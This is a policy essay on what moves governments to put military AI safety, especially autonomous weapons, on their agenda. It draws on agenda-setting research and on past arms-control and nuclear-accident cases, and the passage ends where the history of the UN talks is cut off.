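# What drives governments to put military AI safety on the agenda

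## How problems reach a government's agenda, and how to tell whether an event put them there

Military AI safety is the effort to keep armed forces' artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, lawful and under human control. Much of it concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. UN documents usually call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Military AI safety also covers decision support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions to a human who formally decides, and any use of AI in nuclear command, where an error could do more harm than anywhere else. People question whether an autonomous weapon should choose whom to kill at all, and whether an officer using decision support has enough time and information to reject a proposal.

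Governments have attended to these matters in bursts, often around wars, launches of public AI products and warnings from experts. Forty years of political science research on agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get officials' serious attention and others do not, suggests that the link between such events and government attention is much weaker than this timing makes it appear.

### Where governments decide

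Defence ministries make most of the decisions that reach a soldier. They buy the systems, test them, and write the rules on who may use them and with whose approval. A ministry can change its own rules quickly and keep them secret. Legislatures work more slowly and mostly in public. They approve funding, question ministers and generals, and can write limits into law.

The main international forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other arms through separate protocols. Its parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference roughly every five years. The 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on autonomous weapons after three rounds of informal expert meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous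 weapons systems*. All the treaty's parties belong to the group. States outside the treaty, international organisations, campaigners and academics may also attend, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *meetings of the group of governmental experts*.

The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block any proposal, even one about procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, described how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for that November's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers' participation, so the parties met informally. Varella, who writes for a disarmament campaign, calls this hostage-taking. Defenders of consensus would answer that a weapons treaty achieves little without the states that make the weapons. The consensus rule also shaped the November 2026 review conference,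 which ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak outcome to opposition from the United States as well.

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly. All 193 members can vote, and resolutions pass by majority. The Assembly's First Committee deals with disarmament, but Assembly resolutions on such subjects are not binding. The Assembly also includes governments that have never joined the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the GGE, specifically welcomed delegates who were new to the process when he briefed consultations held under Assembly Resolution 79/62 (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

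The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are the newest of these forums. Governments hosted them in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. They cover military AI as a whole, including decision support, and bring together officials, companies and researchers. States can choose whether to endorse the resulting declarations.

### Streams, windows and focusing events

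The most widely used account of how issues reach an agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984 after interviewing people in US health and transport policy. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes its three "streams". In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should address because a statistic changes, a programme performs poorly or something dramatic happens. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, interest-group pressure and the public mood. Kingdon argued that the streams run largely independently of each other. For example, specialists refine solutions to problems that nobody in power cares about, and governments change for reasons unrelated to those problems or solutions.

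Occasionally a problem, a proposal and favourable politics coincide. Suppose targeting software contributes to an attack on an ambulance and the press finds out, creating a problem for the government. A proposal already exists because a group of lawyers drafted a rule on human approval three years earlier. The politics are favourable because a new defence minister wants to distance herself from her predecessor. For a few weeks there is a policy window, a short period in which change is possible. Someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, still has to take the draft to the minister and argue that it addresses the problem in the news. Without the draft, or with a minister who had just promised to buy software faster, the window would close without any change in policy.

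Kingdon wrote mainly about how issues get onto the agenda, and later scholars have added a second stage. In the version by Herweg and colleagues that Signé summarises, an "agenda window" produces a proposal and a separate "decision window" determines whether it is adopted. Party numbers and veto powers come in at the second stage. In the CCW, one unpersuaded government can block adoption, so an atrocity could push autonomous weapons to the top of every delegation's agenda without leading to an agreement.

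Public alarm also has less influence on the agenda than it may appear to. Signé reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that legislators' attention to AI followed the public's only when the discussion was about economics. Discussion of ethics had no such effect, even though legislators' own interest in AI ethics was growing. The study was not about defence policy, but campaigners usually present autonomous weapons as an ethical question, which is the kind of public concern that Schiff found Congress did not follow.

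Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the push that a problem sometimes needs to reach the agenda, which could include a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters and industrial accidents since the 1990s, narrowed the term to something researchers can measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-authored, restates his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of harm. The harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

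The term is "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will matter. Birkland (2019), in the conference paper *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, concedes that his theory works only in retrospect, because researchers judge an event's force by what follows it. In his own work, he looked for effects in the two years after an event. If researchers apply the label "focusing event" only to events that changed policy, the claim that focusing events change policy becomes true by definition.

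In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that what follows an event depends heavily on who is already organised. Interest groups often work to expand the issue or to contain it, and results vary with the make-up of the policy community. In Signé's summary of Birkland's conclusion, an event does not open a window automatically. It has a better chance where the public already takes an interest, the causes and harms are clear, and groups are ready to mobilise. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States draw just as much attention but seldom produce laws. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Organised groups can therefore block change as well as bring it about. DeLeo and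 colleagues add, from research on flooding, that single events tend not to open windows and that experience has to accumulate first.

Military AI fits the definition awkwardly. When a missile hits a school, the deaths may be known everywhere within hours, but the software's role may emerge months later or never. The public and the ministry then learn of the problem at different times, and the shock has faded by the time outsiders understand it. Much of the relevant change is also gradual. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition because it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, although it transformed the agendas of Congress and the press. Product launches also fit poorly. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) treats the release of the chatbot ChatGPT as a focusing event, but its evidence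 is 3.8 million tweets, which measure public discussion rather than government action. OpenAI also planned the launch, whereas Birkland reserves the term for events that the main actors cannot plan.

### What happens to attention afterwards

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle", which Simonpoli (2023) summarizes in a study guide for students at the London School of Economics. In the first stage, a bad condition exists, but hardly anyone notices except those who suffer from it. A striking event then causes alarm, along with optimism that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a real solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines as some people lose heart, others feel threatened and many get bored. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention, though interest occasionally revives.

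Downs thought an issue was especially likely to go this way if most people do not suffer from the problem, if a majority or a powerful minority benefits from the arrangements that cause it, and if it is not dramatic enough to hold the public's attention. Military AI meets at least the first two conditions. People who are bombed rarely vote in the country attacking them, and armed forces and their suppliers benefit from faster targeting.

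He based the cycle on his impressions of environmental politics, without measuring it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it by counting every time the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade, after which activity fell but stayed above its earlier level. Across five areas that included defence and foreign affairs, it averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before. Defence itself went from 13 events in 1933–39 to 250 in the 1940s, and then to 81, 29 and 38 in the following periods. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that governments can reorganise offices without changing policy. The defence peak also reflected a world war and its aftermath rather than an ordinary rise in public concern. Even so, their figures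 give some reason to look for what remains after news coverage fades, such as an office, a reporting duty or a standing group of experts.

Frank Baumgartner, Bryan Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, argue that policy areas are usually stable, with occasional bursts of rapid change. Most of the time a small community of specialists handles an issue out of sight, helped by a reassuring public image. US civilian nuclear power had an image of progress and expertise until opponents replaced it with one of danger. When an image changes like this, new participants come in, the issue moves up to presidents and legislatures, and each step makes the next more likely. They compare this to a pile of sand onto which grains fall one at a time. Most landslides are small and a few are huge, but a huge one need not have a huge cause. The size of a government's reaction is therefore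 a poor guide to the importance of the event just before it.

Baumgartner and colleagues' American example shows how hard it can be to find the cause even with good data. In the late 1960s, as riots broke out in many cities, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The researchers say they cannot single out any of the three trends as the primary cause, because each reinforced the others.

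### Five levels of change

People who claim that an event "changed everything" often group together results of very different importance. Placing each result on a scale, where each level is harder to reach than the one before, helps to distinguish them.

1. Attention. Officials and the public talk about the problem. One October the Netherlands held a briefing on autonomous weapons beside the meetings of the First Committee, which the UN disarmament office describes in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Delegates heard about the group's work, and attending committed them to nothing.
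2. A place on an official agenda. A body sets time aside and gives somebody a mandate. The CCW's parties did this in 2013, when they told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons.
3. An agreed text. Governments accept common wording without taking on a legal duty. In 2018 the CCW's parties agreed on ten guiding principles for the GGE's work.
4. A binding rule. Internationally this means a treaty or protocol, and autonomous weapons still have none of their own. A ministry can also bind its own forces. Since 2012 a US Department of Defense directive has required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them.
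5. Changed military practice. Armed forces do something differently. If an air force gave its analysts twice as long to check each target that software proposed, it would have reached this level, with or without a written rule.

The scale ranks steps by difficulty, but governments do not have to take them in order. For example, a ministry can issue a binding instruction that the public never hears about, and an army can sign a rule without changing what it does. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing programmes.

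### Telling "after" from "because of"

Consider an invented country whose defence ministry uses targeting software.

- January, year one: the ministry appoints a team to write rules for the software and sets a deadline of October, year two.
- September, year one: the team circulates a full draft.
- May, year two: an ally's strike, planned with similar software, kills forty civilians. Coverage lasts for weeks.
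- October, year two: the ministry issues its rules.

The dates fit two explanations. The massacre in May may have prompted the reform five months later, or the ministry may have been meeting a deadline for work already under way in January. Comparing the September draft with the final text would help decide between them. If they match, the strike explains very little. If the team added a requirement for a second human check in June, the strike may well explain that clause, though not the existence of the rules. If the ministry had been about to drop the whole project in April, the strike may have saved it.

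The first step is to establish whether work on the rule began before the event. If it did, the event may still have mattered because, as Birkland argues, an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. But an early start narrows the claim from "the event caused the rule" to "the event hastened or altered it", which drafts and minutes can support or refute.

Another test is to compare governments by how exposed they were to the event. If the event influenced them, the more exposed ones should have responded more, whether they were neighbours of the war, allies of the army concerned or buyers of the same software. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, for instance, allows such a comparison because it spread fallout over some countries and largely spared others. But exposure can have opposite effects, since a state under attack may see the dangers of autonomous weapons most clearly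 and also want the weapons most. Birkland notes that the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 revived debates about nuclear power in the United States and Europe, and that countries drew different conclusions from it.

It also helps to look for similar events that led to no government action, because people remember the oil spill that produced a law and forget the others. If three comparable strikes brought no new rules and a fourth did, whatever was different the fourth time probably explains why, perhaps a new minister or a campaign that had a text ready by then. No two wars are alike, so someone can always object that the comparison is unfair.

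The last check is whether a scheduled review, an election or an existing campaign could also explain the change. For example, according to a United Nations transcript, the CCW's GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, at the end of a three-year mandate that the treaty's parties had given it in 2023. Because diplomats set that timetable in advance, the report's timing is not evidence that a war that began in 2026 prompted it. The war might still have affected what the report said or how hard some delegations fought over it.

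Statistics are of limited help here because there are few events to study. DeLeo and colleagues could estimate how disease outbreaks affected the press and Congress because they had about a hundred quarters of data, from 1995 to 2020, on case numbers, newspaper stories and entries in the Congressional Record. Nobody has a comparable count of military AI failures, and there are perhaps a dozen events that might have moved governments. Suppose a researcher compares four periods that had a shocking event with four similar periods that did not, and finds new rules in three of the periods with an event and one of those without. Even if the four rules had fallen among the eight periods at random, three or more would have landed in periods with an event in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about 24 percent of the time. The periods are also not independent, since governments watch the same wars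 and copy one another's texts.

Secrecy makes this worse. If one of the quiet periods also produced a rule, but the ministry classified it, the same calculation gives 50 percent. The hidden rules are also unlikely to be a random selection, because a government has most reason to publish its safeguards when the public is angry and least when nobody is asking about them. The public record will then show rules clustering after scandals even if ministries write them at a steady pace, which makes events look more influential than they are. A dated draft, a mandate or a voting record from before the event is better evidence than a count of later announcements.

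## How earlier crises did or did not lead to agreements, 1962 to 2011

For several crises of the past sixty years, the drafts and minutes are public, and they show that governments had usually made extensive proposals before the crisis began.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within ten months they had signed two agreements, one setting up a direct communications link between their capitals (the "hotline") and one partially banning nuclear tests.

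The first agreement, on 20 June 1963, set up a hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States had already called for "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal that July. Both proposals were small parts of plans for general disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate its own from the rest. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States argued in a working paper that the two sides could agree on such measures one at a time. The crisis seems to have led them to agree on this modest measure separately from the stalled disarmament plans.

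The test ban had a longer history. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese) traces the first Soviet proposal to May 1955. Radioactive fallout created public pressure for a ban, especially after an American test in 1954 exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Formal talks began in 1958 and stalled over inspections. American officials wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, because they doubted that instruments alone could tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought the inspectors would be spies. Leaving underground tests out of the ban was one way to avoid the problem. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that the United States had suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

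After the missile crisis Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, the Americans wanted more, and the talks stalled again. He kept rejecting a partial ban until late spring 1963, then accepted one in early July, after a conciliatory speech by President Kennedy. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. Burr and Montford say the crisis made both sides more eager for a treaty, but they also describe motives that had little to do with Cuba. Kennedy wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and his envoy believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate China. The crisis was probably one of several reasons both sides agreed to a proposal that had been available for four years.

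The treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air. It moved testing underground, where it continued for three decades, partly because Kennedy had promised his generals an ambitious underground programme in return for their support. Kimball and Boese write that public pressure for a complete ban weakened once the visible explosions stopped. Negotiators did not finish one until 1996.

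### Three nuclear accidents

Three accidents at civilian nuclear plants allow a closer comparison because the UN-affiliated International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was the main forum for the international response to each.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission's report led the US regulator to reform operator training and emergency planning, and the industry set up its own inspection body by the end of the year. No treaty followed. The Option Space, an online publication on AI and geopolitics, covers the accident in a study of "warning shots", events that make an extreme future risk vivid to policymakers and the public. The study attributes the lack of a treaty to two facts: the harm stayed inside one country, and the accident exposed failures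 in American regulation rather than a gap in international law.

Governments saw a gap in international nuclear rules before Chernobyl. IAEA lawyers recount in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States submitted a resolution asking the agency to convene a group to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency help. But governments expected a binding text to take too long and settled for voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985.

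On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had admitted to an accident. On 26 September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one obliging states to report accidents that could affect other countries and the other covering emergency assistance. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reported that the first was based on earlier reporting guidelines, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft. Asked what the new agreement would have changed in April, the agency's head, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation." On the five-level scale, Chernobyl moved accident reporting from an agreed text to a binding rule.

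To reach agreement quickly, the conference put off proposals to cover smaller accidents and accidents with nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states promised only to disclose a weapons accident if it seemed likely to affect a neighbour. Berthold Moser, a lawyer writing in the same OECD and IAEA volume, explains that such states were not prepared to accept international regulation of their military sector. For military AI, perhaps the most discouraging detail is that governments kept their weapons out of the treaty even with fallout over half a continent.

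In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled. The accident has the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl. On 22 September all 151 IAEA members endorsed an action plan (IAEA, 2011). The response took about as long as it had in 1986, but this time compliance was voluntary. Reuters' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (2011) reported that the agency had weakened its drafts over a few weeks as it sought a compromise between states that wanted binding rules and states that wanted to keep safety a national matter. Canada told the IAEA's board that others would see the plan as a "timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency's Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

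Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter standards. In February 2015, diplomats from 77 countries adopted a non-binding declaration instead, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported. Opponents argued that an amendment would get stuck in national parliaments, according to *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015).

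The agency and its experts were in place in both 1986 and 2011, and by 2015 there was a draft as well. One difference is that Chernobyl's fallout landed on many countries, whereas most of the damage from Fukushima fell on Japan. Another is that reformers in 1986 wanted a duty to warn neighbouring countries, which places little burden on a government until it has an accident. After Fukushima they wanted compulsory outside monitoring of power plants, which is a burden every year, and the states with the most plants have the most to lose. The burden of the proposed rules may explain the different outcomes better than the size of the accidents.

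### Three weapons bans

Treaties on particular weapons are more relevant to military AI safety, and campaigners often cite them. In the first case, governments had hardly any harm to react to.

Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers as early as 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland in 1986, but most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, as Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on how battlefield lasers injure the eye, how sudden blindness compares with other wounds, and whether existing law already forbade such weapons.

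The chance to act on laser weapons came in 1993, when France and other parties to the CCW asked for a review conference to tighten the rules on landmines. Sweden pressed until the request left room for a new protocol, but lasers did not get a session until the third of four preparatory meetings. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers, and only the United States opposed one altogether.

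In spring 1995 a Chinese company used a leaflet at an arms fair to advertise a portable laser that would "injure or dizzy" enemy eyes. A rifle-mounted laser that could blind people a kilometre away was about to go into production for the US Army. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer treat the problem as remote. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon announced that it would support a ban. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

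Blinding lasers had at least one reported victim. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) relayed the ICRC's account of an American soldier who lost his sight in the 1991 Gulf War after a flash from an Iraqi bunker. But a single injury four years earlier was hardly a focusing event.

Armies also gave up little, because the protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and does not restrict range-finders or target designators. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, presents the ban as a model for autonomous weapons. It argues that militaries accepted the ban partly because the weapons would be cheap and would spread, so any advantage to rich countries would be short-lived. That reasoning could apply to small autonomous drones, but the parallel is weakened because autonomy has many more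 military uses than deliberate blinding.

The same review conference made much less progress on landmines, its main subject. After further sessions it closed on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules but no ban, although more than 40 states wanted one. According to Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, Canada then invited the states in favour of a ban to Ottawa that October. At the end of the meeting its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austria circulated a draft within weeks. The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Delegates could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, but only governments that had already endorsed the aim of a ban could vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and did not get it. In December the treaty was signed by 121 states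 according to Maslen and Herby, or 122 according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2017).

No single event explains the Ottawa Convention. Mines had been maiming civilians for decades, but according to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Convention and the Nobel Prize*, they became an international issue only in the early 1990s, through aid groups working in heavily mined countries. Maslen and Herby do credit the press attention after the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines. But she died on 31 August 1997, the day before the Oslo conference opened. By then Austria had written its third draft, Norway had announced the voting rules, and Canada had long since set the deadline. Her death may have made it harder for governments to weaken the text, but it cannot explain why they were negotiating one.

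The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often fail to explode, had a clearer trigger. During the war of July and August 2006, Israel fired about four million of these bomblets into southern Lebanon, and as many as a million failed to explode, according to UN figures in The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. That November the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, and on the last day of their conference Norway announced that it would start its own process. According to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012), 46 states committed themselves in February 2007 to a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 states adopted one in Dublin on 30 May 2008, 21 months after the war.

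Work on a cluster munitions ban had also begun before the 2006 war in Lebanon. A timeline in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Cluster munitions* shows that campaigners had formed a coalition in November 2003, and that Belgium banned the weapons and Norway suspended their use in May 2006, two months before the fighting. Many governments had been arguing that existing law was good enough. The war provided evidence against this, as groups in the coalition quickly documented what unexploded bomblets were doing to Lebanese villages. *WILPF report from the 2006 Review Conference* (Fihn and Harrison, 2006) describes how a subject that some states had hardly mentioned became one of the main issues of the meeting. The war probably hastened a ban that some governments already wanted.

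When negotiations on cluster munitions moved from the consensus forum to Norway's process, some of the most important states stayed away. The Acronym Institute lists China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States among the absent users and producers. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly. The researchers still recommend the same method for autonomous weapons, with a shared goal, a deadline, voting and a seat for civil society. They believe the treaty has damaged the reputation of states that use cluster munitions, though they do not try to measure that damage.

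### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space draws on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19 to derive five conditions that make a warning shot more likely to lead to an international agreement.

1. Existing institutions. A body with technical expertise and diplomatic standing can call states together and draft quickly, as the IAEA did in 1986.
2. Clear attribution. The cause is beyond serious dispute. In the study's view, the quarrel over where COVID-19 came from got in the way of cooperation.
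3. Harm across borders. Several countries suffer directly and so share an interest in a remedy.
4. Political alignment. Governments have enough reason to cooperate despite their rivalries.
5. Available solutions. When scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for the gases responsible, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later.

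The study does not centre on weapons, so the three bans are a useful test.

| Condition | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Landmines, 1997 | Cluster munitions, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes, the CCW | The CCW failed to agree on a ban | The CCW failed to agree on a mandate |
| Clear attribution | Almost no harm to attribute | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | No | Mostly within mined countries | Mostly within the countries attacked |
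| Political alignment | Yes, once the US changed its policy | Among willing states only | Among willing states only |
| Available solutions | Swedish and ICRC drafts | Austrian draft | Drafts by Norway and its partners |

Harm across borders is the weakest explanation for these agreements. Landmines stay where they are buried, and most of the governments that signed the Ottawa treaty were not protecting their own citizens. Aid workers, doctors and survivors persuaded them to care about people in other countries. Blinding lasers had done almost no harm when governments agreed to ban them. The ICRC's medical evidence persuaded them, as a disaster might otherwise have done.

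The condition on institutions needs rewording to include how they make decisions. In 1996 and 2006 the CCW had the members and expertise to negotiate a ban, but could not adopt one because it needed everyone's consent. How much political alignment an agreement requires also depends on the decision rule. Under the Oslo rules of 1997, by contrast, states that objected could stay away and not be bound by the treaty.

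Only the last condition, a ready text, held in all three cases. It also held in several failures, so it looks close to necessary for an agreement but far from sufficient. The Swiss amendment of 2015 failed even though it was a finished proposal, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *History* mentions seven states that proposed a ban on a class of fragmentation weapons in 1974 without success.

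The Option Space acknowledges some of its limits. It selected cases that were well documented, discrete, often cited in debates about AI, and varied in outcome, and it describes its findings as a rough map, not a predictive model. Five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, but the study has only four main cases. Adding Cuba, Fukushima and the three weapons bans brings the total to nine, which is still too few to show which of the five overlapping conditions determined the outcomes.

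Hindsight is a more serious problem. An analyst who knows that a treaty followed will look for political alignment and find it. In April 1986 the Cold War was continuing and the Soviet government was concealing the Chernobyl accident, so a careful observer would probably have judged that alignment was absent. The study counts Soviet openness among the favourable conditions, but much of that openness came after the explosion. The term "warning shot" has a similar problem. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* relays the writer Gwern's objection that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw and not something they observe, so one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug.

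Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Their dataset avoids relying on hand-picked cases, but it cannot show how often crises lead to agreements because it leaves out every crisis that produced none. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight of any kind, so a crisis can lead to a binding rule without anyone checking whether armies follow it.

### What a military AI accident would lack

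Attribution is the condition that a military AI accident would be least likely to meet. Swedish detectors picked up Chernobyl's radiation regardless of what Moscow admitted, and aid workers could find and photograph unexploded munitions in Lebanese fields. Software leaves no comparable evidence at the site of an explosion. A missile makes the same crater whether an analyst aimed it unaided or on a program's suggestion. The army that fired the missile holds all the evidence that would distinguish the two cases (logs, software versions and target files), and it has good reasons, some of them legitimate, to keep that evidence secret.

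Even with access to the files, governments could still disagree about what failed. An American missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, probably because, according to Wan and colleagues, a targeting system held old data that still listed the building as military. A government could blame the software, the people who maintained the data, or the officers who relied on both. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and a ministry that blames the people who maintained the data can fix its database without accepting any rule on AI.

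The kind of cross-border harm that mattered in 1986 would usually be missing too. A faulty wartime strike normally hits people in enemy territory and leaves the attacker's allies and most neutral states unharmed. Political alignment would be weak for the reason Moser gave about nuclear weapons, and weaker still during a war, when each side expects its AI to help it win.

The other two conditions appear closer to being met, at least formally. Governments have a forum in the CCW and years of draft language on autonomous weapons, although the consensus rule left the 2026 review conference without a mandate to negotiate. They have prepared much less for decision support systems, the kind of software at issue in Minab. Military AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, which had its own technical staff and enough trust from rival powers to bring them into negotiations over reactors within weeks.

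A false alarm in nuclear command that brought two powers close to launching would differ from other accidents in threatening both of them, and their neighbours, at once. The nearest precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The first measure to follow it was a modest one, a teletype link between Washington and Moscow that both governments had already proposed in outline.

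## How autonomous weapons reached the UN agenda without a disaster, 2004 to 2013

In November 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed unanimously to hold talks on autonomous weapons. No strike, accident or leak had prompted the decision, and campaigners said the weapons they wanted to ban did not exist yet.

Whether that was true depends on which weapons count as autonomous. In *Army of None* (2018), a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre described an Israeli drone, the Harpy, that can circle over a wide area for up to two and a half hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. He also said that at least 30 countries had air and missile defences with an automatic mode. But those weapons mainly shoot at radars and incoming missiles, and they had left no recognised group of victims whose stories a campaign could tell.

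### From four academics to a coalition

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who has followed the subject since 2007, dates the first warnings about autonomous weapons to 2004 (*The Politics of Advocacy*, World Politics Review). *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) gives a fuller history. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of campaigning, began calling on states to negotiate a code of conduct. Two years later he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They sought support from the large disarmament organisations, but Human Rights Watch and the ICRC dismissed the subject as "too science-fiction". In spring 2011 no non-governmental organisation (NGO) had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

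Within two and a half years it was on the agenda of a UN treaty body:

- September 2011: the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, mentioned automated weapons in a speech in San Remo.
- October 2011: the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch, which staff passed around for about a year without urgency.
- 5 March 2012: Article 36, a small group that two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign had founded the year before, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban.
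- 17 November 2012: seven NGOs, including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, agreed in New York to form a coalition, by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's dating.
- 19 November 2012: Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*.
- 21 November 2012: the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09.
- 23 April 2013: the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London, where a friendly-looking robot handed out stickers near Parliament.
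- May 2013: Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council.
- November 2013: the CCW's parties agreed to hold talks.

*Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person gives the command to fire, as with a remote-controlled drone. With a human "on the loop", the machine picks the target but a person can stop it. "Out of the loop" weapons need no human at all. Human Rights Watch called this last type "fully autonomous", along with weapons whose supervisor has too little control to make a difference. The report argued that such weapons could not comply with the laws of war, which require human judgement, and that states should ban their development, production and use before anyone built them. When the report came out, Carpenter predicted that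 the issue would move from the sidelines to the centre of the disarmament agenda.

Heyns made the milder request that governments suspend work on these weapons at home until they had agreed on international rules. His report is dated 9 April 2013, two weeks before the London launch, so the launch cannot have prompted it.

### The Pentagon's directive

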